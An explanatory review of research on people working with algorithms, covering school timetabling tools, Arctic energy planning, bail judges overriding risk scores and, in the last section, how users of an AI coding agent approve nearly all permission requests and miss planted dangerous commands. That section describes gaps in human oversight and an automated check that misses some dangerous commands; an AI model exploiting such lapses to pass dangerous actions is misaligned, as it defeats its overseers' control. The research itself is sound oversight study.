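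The average hides a large difference between people who got the start time they wanted and people who did not:

| Start time the respondent's school received | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

Black respondents averaged 2.98, compared with 3.24 for white and 3.41 for Asian respondents. Response rates ranged from under 10 percent at some schools to almost 50 percent at others. Patel reweighted the answers to match the district's racial makeup, which barely changed the average. But reweighting by race cannot correct for any difference in response rates between unhappy and satisfied parents of the same race.

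The survey also missed the policy's main beneficiaries, high school students. SFUSD (2022) invited only the families and staff of elementary and K-8 schools, so it did not ask high schools whether their students were sleeping more. Doctors recommend later starts for teenagers, but a later start may inconvenience the parents of younger children. Patel estimates that each minute by which a school's start moved later lowered satisfaction by 0.031 points, or about a point and a half for a 50-minute shift.

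### Would the same tools have saved Boston's timetable?

Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) write in *Let's Have a Conversation* that Boston's attempt failed because people felt excluded, and that San Francisco's interactive tools helped people agree on a schedule. This is plausible, but Martin helped to design both projects, and a comparison of two cities is not a controlled experiment. Other factors may also have helped San Francisco. It had a legal deadline, and its schools were teaching online when the project began. By the time of the announcement, nobody had followed the old timetable for more than a year, so families had less reason to defend their old routines.

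San Francisco also changed less. The figures in the district's announcement imply that about 62 percent of schools got a new start time, compared with 84 percent under Boston's plan, and many of the San Francisco schools moved by less than an hour. These smaller changes may explain much of the calmer reception. But the tool may have helped keep them small, since INFORMS reports that officials could see how each option would disrupt existing routines. They could then avoid the most disruptive timetables before anyone protested.

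Boston's officials also had plenty of scenarios to choose from, but San Francisco's could explore a new concern on their own by ticking a box and seeing the consequences in less than a minute.

It is harder to tell how much say families had. Drossman and colleagues list parents and principals among the people who used the tools, but the accounts from UVA Darden and INFORMS mostly describe policymakers and district leaders. Eight months after the new timetable took effect, the district sent out its survey asking families which of the three start times they preferred.

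The evidence that the tool helped officials is therefore stronger than the evidence that it won over families. *Management Science* published the study in a special issue. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* classifies it as theory and implementation, but labels several other papers in the issue as field experiments. The introduction also credits the project with improving satisfaction, but the survey came only after the change, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. A proper test would need several similar districts, only some of which used the tools.

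### What the residents of Longyearbyen chose

Vågerö and colleagues gave a similar tool to residents of Longyearbyen, a settlement on the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard. It is about 950 kilometres from mainland Norway, too far for a power cable. The settlement has replaced its coal-fired power plant with a diesel one and is planning a cleaner system. The researchers computed 56,050 energy system designs that could work there. In March 2024 they spent five days in public places asking residents to design their own, and 126 people did, about 5 percent of the population.

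Each participant had five sliders, which set the investment in wind, solar power, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen. Moving one slider changed the range of the others, so nobody could choose a system that would leave the town without power. The screen showed how the current design would affect emissions, prices, land use and the view, among other things. A line on each slider marked the cheapest design, but the tool opened on a random design. Participants could choose any design that cost up to 2.25 times as much as the cheapest one.

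The cheapest design included little solar power or hydrogen, but most participants invested heavily in both. Their typical spending on wind and imported fuels was close to the optimum. When asked afterwards what they had prioritised, 69 percent named emissions, 49 percent the system's vulnerability and 47 percent the price of electricity. The tool seems to have let people act on these priorities. For every measure except the price of heat, people who said they cared about it chose designs that did better on it, on average, than those chosen by people who did not.

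The costs are much harder to interpret, because most participants designed systems that cost more than they said they would pay, even though almost half had prioritised the price of electricity. The median design cost 91 percent more than the optimum (average 81 percent), while the median extra cost that participants said they would accept was 15 percent (average 26 percent).

Vågerö and colleagues question how well people understood the extra cost and who they thought would pay it. The tool may also have raised the figure, because there are more ways to build an expensive system than a cheap one. If the range of possible designs widens in proportion to the extra budget in all five dimensions, half of the permitted designs cost at least 109 percent more than the optimum. Someone who started from a random design and adjusted the sliders without thinking about money would probably end up with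 a very expensive system.

The 91 percent figure shouldn't be treated as the amount residents are willing to pay, and the 15 percent figure isn't a firm limit, because people gave it without seeing what they would have to give up. The next step would be to show each participant the best design they could get for 15 percent extra and ask whether they still wanted the expensive one. Many might accept the cheaper design, because the researchers found that even fairly cheap designs could balance emissions against vulnerability, while reducing vulnerability further required a lot more money.

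### Can a chatbot help people explore?

Researchers had to build custom tools for San Francisco and Longyearbyen, and few towns can afford that. Drossman and colleagues tested whether a language model could do some of this work by talking to officials in ordinary English. A school principal is unlikely to specify weights and constraints, but can say that families would hate an earlier start.

The researchers used a reduced version of San Francisco's problem, with ten schools, 5,857 students and three possible start times, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, timetables. Testing thousands of conversations with real people would have been slow and expensive, so language models played the stakeholders. Each stakeholder had a hidden formula that scored every timetable, but described its preferences loosely, as a person might. A second language model, the *optimisation agent*, asked questions, built a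 mathematical model of the problem and proposed timetables for the stakeholder to criticise. The researchers could then use the hidden formula to check whether the final timetable was the best one for that stakeholder.

Across nearly 3,500 conversations, the agents found the best timetable 65 percent of the time when they could go back and forth with the stakeholder, but only 17 percent of the time in a single exchange, even when the stakeholder tried to give all the relevant information at the start. Seeing a proposed timetable evidently prompted stakeholders to mention preferences they had left out of their opening description.

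Agents with specialised instructions and tools found better timetables in fewer exchanges than general-purpose chatbots did. The chatbots sometimes listed possible timetables instead of using optimisation software, and sometimes wrote code with modelling errors. Such errors are especially dangerous because an official without technical training cannot tell that the software has solved a slightly different problem. The agents' advantage persisted from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, though it shrank as the models improved.

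No real parent or principal took part in these conversations. A simulated stakeholder can give vague answers, but the formula behind them never changes. Real people sometimes change their minds, as the kidney study found, and they may also distrust the software or run out of patience. Each simulated conversation served one stakeholder, whereas Boston had thousands of families who wanted different things. The 65 percent figure is therefore evidence that an agent can learn what a single, consistent user wants. The experiment did not test whether an agent could help a divided district agree on a timetable.

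### How an imperfect shortlist can still help

Nobody can look through 59,049 timetables, so any usable tool has to show people a small selection. The algorithm that makes the selection may rank the options differently than they would. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that such a shortlist can still improve people's choices, and can improve them more than a shortlist from an algorithm that shares their preferences exactly.

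In one example, Alice can take three routes. Route 1 is best for her, then route 2, then route 3, but only route 1 has any value to her. When she chooses alone, she mistakes route 2 for the best one 10 percent of the time. A map application ranks the routes 1, 3, 2 and shows her the first two. She never confuses route 1 with route 3, so she picks correctly every time. An application that shared her ranking would show her routes 1 and 2, and she would still make the same mistake.

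The benefit depends on the best option being on the list. Suppose 95 of every 100 users are like Alice and 5 are like Bob, for whom route 2 is best. Both types choose correctly 90 percent of the time when they see all three routes. Without the application, 90 of the 100 users take their best route. With it, all 95 users like Alice take theirs, but none of the users like Bob can, because route 2 is not on the list. Song and colleagues use *uplift* for the stricter standard that every type of user must do better than they would alone. They prove that the algorithm with the highest total benefit never varies its rankings at random. In some populations, however, only an algorithm with some randomness can achieve uplift.

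These results come from proofs and simulations, with no human participants. They also assume that each person has a true favourite and sometimes fails to recognise it. That assumption fits a choice of route better than Boston's dispute over school times, where a parent who preferred the old timetable was not necessarily mistaken. Leaving a tempting but bad option off the list helps Alice, but officials could use the same technique to remove an option that residents like and the officials do not.

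### Who sets the margin and the menu?

Modellers usually set the margin. Lombardi and Pfenninger allowed 10 percent extra cost in a study of Portugal's energy system, while the Longyearbyen team allowed 125 percent. A narrow margin can exclude the design that people would have preferred, while a wide one lets them spend money that may belong to somebody else and makes "near-optimal" a loose description. The margin also limits only the total cost, so a timetable that costs a district 1 percent more than the optimum may still be terrible for one neighbourhood, and the formula would not show it.

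Who participates matters as much. Vågerö and colleagues cite a review that found only one in six participatory modelling studies included anyone from outside academia. Their own participants were people who happened to be in public places in Longyearbyen that week and were willing to stop.

People who do take part can choose only from the options they are shown. Lombardi and Pfenninger point out that large energy models have too many near-optimal designs to compute them all. Modellers must therefore decide which differences to look for, usually without knowing which ones people care about. Lombardi and Pfenninger generated 260 designs for Portugal, some of which used as much or as little as possible of a single technology, such as offshore wind.

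One proposal lets people's reactions guide a second search. Participants first pick their favourite designs, without having to explain why. The program then identifies what is unusual about each favourite, such as 15 percent more battery storage than the average design, and generates more designs with those features. The researchers tested this with preferences they had invented, and the second search produced more designs that matched those preferences. A real resident might pick a design for a reason that has nothing to do with its unusual features, in which case the program would generate more designs with features the resident doesn't care about.

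A project in North Carolina shows more fully how much control the people who draw up the options have. Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools had not properly redrawn its attendance boundaries, which determine each child's default school, for about 30 years. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (Guan, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers and the district redrew 67 of these boundaries at once, for more than 50,000 students. The main aims were to make transport more efficient and to improve the mix of richer and poorer students in each school.

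District staff improved the model in several ways. After seeing an early set of maps, one of them asked whether the district could make the same gains without splitting more groups of classmates between schools when they moved up to the next level. The researchers added this as a constraint. Staff also noticed that the measure of disadvantage had missed some rural areas with many poor white families. Someone who did not know the county might never have spotted this in a spreadsheet of summary statistics. The researchers widened the measure, and the share of students it classed as disadvantaged rose from about 40 to 50 percent.

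Families gave their views mainly through a survey that drew more than 8,400 responses. It asked them to rank six possible priorities for assigning students to schools. More than half of the responses came from white people, although only about a third of students are white, so the researchers reweighted the answers. If half of a school's students were black but only 30 percent of its respondents were, the black respondents' answers counted for half of that school's result.

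The researchers used only three of the six factors to set the weights in the objective function: distance from home, social and economic diversity, and staying with classmates. They left out academic performance, which received the most first-place rankings, and special programmes, which also ranked highly at many schools. They reasoned that a district can improve a school's results or move its programmes, so it should not draw a map as if these were permanent features of a building. They did not offer school safety as an option, because people have used it elsewhere as a coded way to express racial preferences.

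These are good reasons, and no boundary can make a weak school strong by itself. Still, the weights reflect what families want less well than the size of the survey suggests. Someone who ranked distance fourth, after academic performance, special programmes and avoiding overcrowding, was counted as if distance were their top priority. The researchers explain this openly, but a parent who filled in the survey could easily have expected something else.

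The district released the first maps for comment and received more than 4,000 responses within weeks. In May 2026 the school board approved the new boundaries six to three, according to WHQR's *WS/FCS approves new residential boundaries for 2027-28 school year* (2026). The changes put 11.7 percent of student addresses in new zones. Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools' *Board of Education Wrap-Up* says the maps will shorten bus routes by an average of 1.19 miles. Neither figure measures how much the maps will mix richer and poorer pupils.

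Families who dislike their new school can keep the old one if they provide their own transport. This is a valuable concession that Boston's families never got, but it most helps parents who have a car and the time to drive. The district plans to review the boundaries at least every five years.

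## Do decisions improve when a person may overrule the algorithm?

Officials in San Francisco could compare timetables before choosing one, but a court that handles thousands of defendants a year cannot deliberate that way over each case. Instead, an algorithm recommends what to do, and a judge may override it. In one large mid-Atlantic city, judges overrode 18 percent of the recommendations they received between 2016 and 2020. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates that 90 percent of the judges did worse by overriding than the algorithm would have done alone.

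Judges' decisions count as worse here when more of the defendants they release miss a court date or are arrested again. The algorithm predicts these same outcomes, so a judge who overrides it for another reason, such as mercy, will usually look worse by this measure.

### When should an override help?

In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe an algorithm that works from recorded facts such as age and past convictions. The judge knows these facts too, and may notice things that nobody recorded, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. But judges also react to things that predict nothing, including their own tiredness and a defendant's manner. An override improves a forecast when the judge's extra knowledge outweighs the errors these reactions cause. If the algorithm already uses the relevant information well, a judge may add little except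 noise or prejudice.

Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, work out the conditions for a simple kind of override that they call a guardrail. In their example, software advises a petrol station to charge $5.10 a gallon. The manager knows that the station around the corner charges $4.80 and refuses to go above $5.00, so the price becomes $5.00. The manager would have accepted any recommendation below that. The final price is

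X = min(Xₐ, Xₕ)

where Xₐ is the algorithm's price and Xₕ is the manager's cap. There is also an ideal price, which neither of them knows, and the loss, l, grows as the price moves away from it in either direction. The average benefit of the cap is

E[(l(Xₐ) − l(Xₕ)) × 1(Xₕ ≤ Xₐ)]

The last factor equals 1 when the cap is no higher than the algorithm's price and 0 otherwise, so the formula includes only the cases where the cap applies.

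A cap that is never below the ideal price cannot do harm, because it can only bring an excessive price closer to the ideal. A cap below the ideal price may help or harm, depending on how inaccurate the algorithm is. In an invented example, the ideal price is $4.90 and the loss is the square of the error in cents. A rough algorithm recommends $4.70 and $5.10 equally often, while an accurate one recommends $4.88 or $4.92.

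| Manager's cap | Average loss with the rough algorithm | Average loss with the accurate algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 4 |
| $5.00 | 250 | 4 |
| $4.80 | 250 | 100 |
| $4.60 | 900 | 900 |

The $4.80 cap is ten cents too low whichever algorithm the station uses. It still gives better results than the rough algorithm alone, but it makes the accurate algorithm's average loss 25 times larger.

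Chen and colleagues conclude that limits set by people usually add nothing to an algorithm that keeps improving with more data, because the algorithm's errors shrink while the manager's rule of thumb stays the same. In their example, an algorithm estimates a quantity by averaging n past observations, each with variance σ². A cap that does not depend on the data is sure to help if its mean squared error, in the cases where it is too low, is at most σ²/(2n). If the observations have a standard deviation of 10, this allows a typical error of 1 with 50 observations, but only 0.1 with 5,000.

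More data cannot correct an algorithm whose model is wrong. Chen and colleagues analyse algorithms that ignore a competitor, assume the wrong relationship between price and demand, or learn from data that somebody has corrupted. In the competitor case, a manager who knows the rival's price can do better than an algorithm with a large dataset. Suppose a shop sells 100 − 2p + r items, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. The two shops have always changed their prices together, and the algorithm uses only p. It therefore estimates that raising the price by one loses one sale, although the shop would lose two if its rival's price stayed the same. It recommends a price of 50, however many years of sales data it has. If the rival charges 33, the shop's revenue will be about 1,650 at the recommended price and about 2,200 if the manager matches the rival.

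A 2020 field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha fits the theory. Merchants who changed an automated system's advice reduced profits overall but raised them for growing products, which had little sales history for the system to learn from.

The theory does not settle what judges should do. The manager in Chen and colleagues' analysis can only pull back extreme prices, whereas a judge can reverse any recommendation. More important, the manager and the software share the goal of maximizing profit. The formula has a single loss function, so it cannot represent an overseer who disagrees with the algorithm about what counts as a loss.

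### What happens when bail judges overrule a risk score?

Much of the best evidence comes from bail hearings, because some places allow judges to consider only whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime before trial. Researchers can then compare judges and algorithms on the same task. But they can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, dealt with this partly by using the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. They then simulated the results if a machine-learning model had decided instead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48 percent. Stricter judges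 jailed extra people at every level of risk instead of concentrating on the most dangerous defendants.

A model trained to imitate the judges also did better than they did. Such a model reproduces judges' usual habits but not their day-to-day variations, which suggests that the variations made their decisions worse. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges treat noise as signal.

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges who saw an algorithm's advice and could overrule it. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detention only for a 6. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

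Some of these overrides may come from judges who prefer to release more people than the algorithm's designers did. To allow for this, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For example, a judge might release 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those 80 might miss court or be arrested again. If the algorithm had released the 80 with the lowest scores and only 14 had missed court or been arrested again, the judge's discretion would have raised the failure rate from 17.5 to 20 percent. A judge who released more people than the designers preferred, but ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm did, would have the same failure rate as the algorithm.

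The researchers estimated how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their cases show roughly how that whole group behaves when free. The researchers extrapolated from those cases to a release rate of 100 percent.

Judges' overrides raised the failure rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have had fewer failures if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override. But about 10 percent of the judges did better than the algorithm.

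These skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for defendants with similar records. They also had similar backgrounds, except that fewer had worked in law enforcement. Their skill seems to lie in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. After hearing a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for a violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

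A court might want to let only skilled judges override the algorithm, but this study could not identify them because its estimates for individual judges were too imprecise. It reports only the share of judges who beat the algorithm. The judges also had little chance to learn anything new. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant a question. The results might be different in a court where judges learn more during the hearing.

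### The randomised trial

An experiment that shows the score in some cases and hides it in others tests more directly whether the advice improves decisions. In 2023, Imai and colleagues published the first such field trial, using a score called the Public Safety Assessment. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the trial covered 1,891 cases, and the court followed the recommendations 70 percent of the time. Showing the score made no significant difference to how often the court was too lenient or too harsh, judged by who went on to reoffend.

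One possible reason is that the advice was no better than the judge's own decisions. A 2025 reanalysis of the trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the algorithm alone would have produced more errors than the judge made unaided, mostly by requiring cash bail unnecessarily. Angelova and colleagues found the opposite, but the two studies looked at different tools and courts. A city therefore cannot rely on another city's results to assume that its algorithm is better than its judges.

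The trial may also have been too narrow to detect some effects. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes it as an experiment on a judge who decided some cases with the score and others without. A judge who learns from the score in one case may apply the lesson in the next, even when the score is hidden, which would make the measured difference between the two sets of cases too small. Imai and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found none, but acknowledged that the test might have missed them.

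Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time. They propose assigning each decision-maker to a schedule. Some would always have the algorithm, some would never have it, and others would gain or lose it partway through. Researchers could then see whether people's first reaction to the algorithm lasts and whether they make worse decisions after losing it.

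### Can staff spot a wrong score?

Evidence from child-welfare screening is more favourable to human review. In Allegheny County, a technical fault fed incorrect inputs into the risk score that hotline staff use, so some families' scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were more likely to go against the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when doing so required a supervisor's approval.

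Chen and colleagues cite a later paper on the same fault, by Fogliato and others, as evidence that people can make up for an algorithm's defects. The staff probably noticed that some scores did not fit the caller's account or the family's records. The bail judges mostly lacked this kind of independent information.

The fault shows that people can catch some errors, but not that their overrides improve decisions overall. Staff may catch bad scores during a fault and still make decisions worse at other times by overriding good scores. To judge whether human review is worthwhile, a county would need to know how often such faults occur, how many of them staff catch, and how much harm the other overrides do.

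### Does working with AI usually beat working alone?

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions. Combinations tended to outperform both the person and the AI when the person alone was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

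Giving doctors an algorithm may improve a hospital's decisions, even if the doctors override it too often. But if an accurate algorithm already makes the decisions alone, adding a doctor's review may make them worse. Both could happen with the same doctor and the same algorithm, so anyone who claims that human review "works" needs to say what they are comparing it with. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen on predicting crime, participants who saw an algorithm's recommendations made better predictions than those who did not, but much worse ones than the algorithm.

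Most of these experiments gave people a task with a known right answer. That makes them useful for studying forecasts, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, but it also means that participants could not override the AI for a good reason that the answer key left out.

Studies of working professionals also have mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm hired worse employees. A 2022 study found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. Some of these departures may reflect expertise, if doctors know when a guideline does not suit them. In a 2023 experiment, AI predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

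### Virginia's young defendants

In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of non-violent felonies. The state wanted judges to keep many low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines how judges used the score.

They first compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for recommending an alternative to jail. These people were nearly identical otherwise, so any difference in their sentences should be due to the recommendation. Those who narrowly received it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The score influenced judges, although fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one.

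The researchers then compared trends for offenders eligible for a score and those who were not. Overall imprisonment of non-violent offenders did not change, so judges had apparently shifted jail time from people with low scores to people with high ones. If the score had helped judges identify the most dangerous people, reoffending should have fallen, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did.

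One reason was that judges were lenient toward the young. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail than older defendants with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the guidelines. This is a large difference, since only 16 percent of all defendants with high scores avoided jail. After the score was introduced, young defendants' chance of being locked up rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. The researchers estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

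Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so almost every risk score is higher for younger defendants. But youth has also long been a reason for mercy. Every American state has a separate justice system for children, usually up to the age of 18, and several have considered raising the limit. People who favour leniency argue that young adults are more impulsive and more easily led, and that many will grow out of crime. Given this tradition, Stevenson and Doleac think it unlikely that judges were simply misjudging how risky young people are.

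Leniency toward young defendants was probably not the only reason for the disappointing results, because reoffending is hard to predict. The researchers built a machine-learning model from the state's data, and it explained less than 3 percent of the variation in who reoffended. Judges also seem to have lost interest in the official score. In its early years, 45 to 50 percent of low-risk defendants avoided jail, but by 2017 only 35 to 40 percent did.

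Stevenson and Doleac conclude in the version they published in 2024 that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened young people's sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that reoffending would have risen slightly in the same simulation. Whether the judges' discretion made Virginia's sentences better or worse therefore depends on how much weight one gives each result.

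### How a study can count mercy as an error

In an invented example, a judge has room in jail for only one of two defendants who committed the same crime. One is 20 years old and has a 40 percent chance of reoffending if released. The other is 40 and has a 30 percent chance. The algorithm recommends jailing the younger one, but the judge believes that a 20-year-old is less to blame and jails the older one instead. If the judge does this for 100 such pairs, about ten more people will reoffend than if the judge had followed the algorithm, and researchers who measure only reoffending will conclude that the overrides were mistakes.

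Let v be how much worse it is to jail the younger defendant than the older one, measured in reoffences. The judge's choice is right if v is more than 0.1. A study that scores the overrides by reoffending alone in effect sets v to zero. Data on reoffending can't show whether zero is correct, because how much worse it is to jail a young person is a value judgment. Another judge might make the same choices because of a mistaken belief that 20-year-olds are less likely to reoffend. The consequences and the court's records would be the same.

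Angelova and colleagues have a good reply for bail. The law in the city they studied tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, so a judge who is lenient toward young defendants is overruling the legislature as well as the algorithm. They point out that their method would not suit sentencing or college admissions, where decision-makers may lawfully pursue several aims.

Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges are reluctant to jail young people at bail hearings too, whatever the law says. If so, studies of bail have overestimated how often judges misjudge risk. Angelova and colleagues analysed defendants of different ages separately and found similar results. Leniency to the young therefore cannot explain most of the judges' poor performance, and neither can differences in how they treat defendants by race, education or the seriousness of the charge. Judges could still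 be making exceptions for something the researchers did not analyse separately, such as a defendant's sick child at home.

The research on the health-cost score avoided part of the problem by comparing doctors' choices with how ill the patients were rather than with their predicted costs. A doctor was therefore credited for choosing a sicker patient with lower predicted costs. But illness is only one measure, and a doctor might reasonably have chosen a less ill patient who lived alone.

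An unexplained override does not always express a person's values. In Virginia, judges were more likely to spare defendants who were young, female or unemployed, which Stevenson and Doleac think may be mercy. But with the same discretion, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare black defendants with the highest scores than white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences. In the courts that responded most to the score, black defendants' sentences grew by about 17 percent relative to white defendants' after the score was introduced, partly because judges made more exceptions for white defendants with high scores.

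Some decisions to follow or reject advice seem to reflect the decision-maker's own interests rather than a forecast or a principle. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes how much a judge risks by making a decision, because the judge can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

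### How could a study tell a value from a mistake?

A better study would record what judges believe as well as what they decide. Each judge would estimate the defendant's chance of reoffending before seeing the score, then decide after seeing it and give a reason for any override. If judges estimated young defendants' risk accurately but still treated them leniently, a mistake about risk could not explain the leniency.

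The researchers could also give a random half of the judges accurate figures on how often people of each age reoffend. In that half, overrides based on a false belief should become less common, while those based on a belief about blame should continue. Virginia provides weak evidence of this sort, because judges there saw the scores and still spared young defendants. But some of them may not have believed the scores, and one judge compared using the tool to going to psychics.

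Judges can also remain prejudiced after receiving accurate information, so the study would need another test. Judges could read invented case files that were identical except for the defendant's race. A judge who believes that 20-year-olds are less to blame should be equally lenient to black and white 20-year-olds.

| Test | Mistake about risk | Value | Racial prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own estimate of risk | Wrong | May be accurate | May be accurate or wrong |
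| The judge learns the true risk | Fewer overrides | Overrides continue | Overrides may continue |
| The same file with a different race | Same decision | Same decision | Different decision |

These tests have limits. Judges may give respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds, and they may treat an invented file more carefully than the fortieth real one of the day. The study would detect only the prejudices its designers thought to look for. A judge might also sincerely and consistently believe that unemployed people deserve harsher sentences. That belief would count as a value under every test in the table, and the public would still have to decide whether judges should be allowed to act on it.

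The researchers would then have to measure more than reoffending to judge whether the overrides were worthwhile. They could track how long people spent in jail and whether they kept their jobs, and report the results for a range of weights. For the two defendants, they would report that sparing the younger one is justified for anyone who thinks v is above 0.1. Readers could then accept the same facts even if they disagreed about v.

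Some overrides may be wrong under any plausible weights. Rambachan looked for these in a 2024 study, using the same bail data as Kleinberg and colleagues but assuming less about what judges wanted. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Letting an algorithm decide only the kinds of cases where those mistakes occurred improved on the judges' decisions. Whether replacing the judges in every case also improved the results depended on what one wanted from the bail system.

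If a study found that most of Virginia's judges believed in leniency for young defendants, the state could build that leniency into the recommendations, for example by no longer counting youth against a defendant. A 20-year-old's sentence would then depend less on which judge heard the case. The score would also predict reoffending less accurately, because it would no longer use one of its best predictors.

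## Why are override powers left unused or misused, and which rules help?

The bail judges overrode 18 percent of the recommendations they saw. People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks on their own, object far less often. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, by default asked for the user's permission before each action until August 2026. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

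People can approve 97 percent of requests and still be careful. If only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. The important measure is how often people stop the dangerous requests, and Anthropic ran an experiment to measure this.

### Why people approve what they should stop

The company hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary permission request, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

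This looks like *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny, and a heavy workload seems to make it worse. Users reject requests more often when there is something to think about. They reject 39 percent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Part of that difference must be due to taste, since people can dislike a perfectly safe plan.

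The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The decline over a session may also partly reflect who got that far, because people who reached 50 requests may have been clicking fast from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was replacing the requests with an automated check. It says this check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests wear people out. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that the check still missed 11 percent, and he wants independent confirmation of the company's claims about protection from malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

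Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40 percent. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have stopped approving each step and instead watch for trouble. That may be right, but the most common reason for interrupting was to give the agent missing technical details or corrections, and another common one was that it was slow or doing too much. The interruptions show that users are paying attention, but not that they would notice a dangerous command.

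Missing information is another reason people leave the power unused. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by a group of researchers in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's bad advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. A 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County could compare the score with a caller's account, which was more useful than an explanation.

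An overseer may also know that the system is wrong and still agree with it, because agreeing is safer for her. Suppose a case worker thinks the action recommended for a family has a 40 percent chance of going badly, and her alternative a 20 percent chance. She gets one unit of blame if things go badly after she follows the system, since anyone would have done the same, and five if they go badly after she overrides it. Her expected blame is 0.4 for agreeing and 1.0 for overriding, so she agrees, although this doubles the risk to the family. With these numbers, she would override only if her alternative had less than an 8 percent chance of going badly.

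The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Albright's bail study fits it, since a judge can point to the recommendation if something goes wrong. Interviews from an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre also fit, since professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own views of fairness.

### Do professionals correct a discriminatory system?

That experiment tested whether people would resist a system they knew might discriminate. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited 528 members of the public to play job and loan applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up numbers. They also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to give back.

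The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" kind ignored both, which reduced accuracy from about 92 to 85 percent for loans and from 91 to 85 percent for jobs.

Finally, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

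The professionals followed the generic model as much as the fair one, and followed neither very closely. Even when a model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model.

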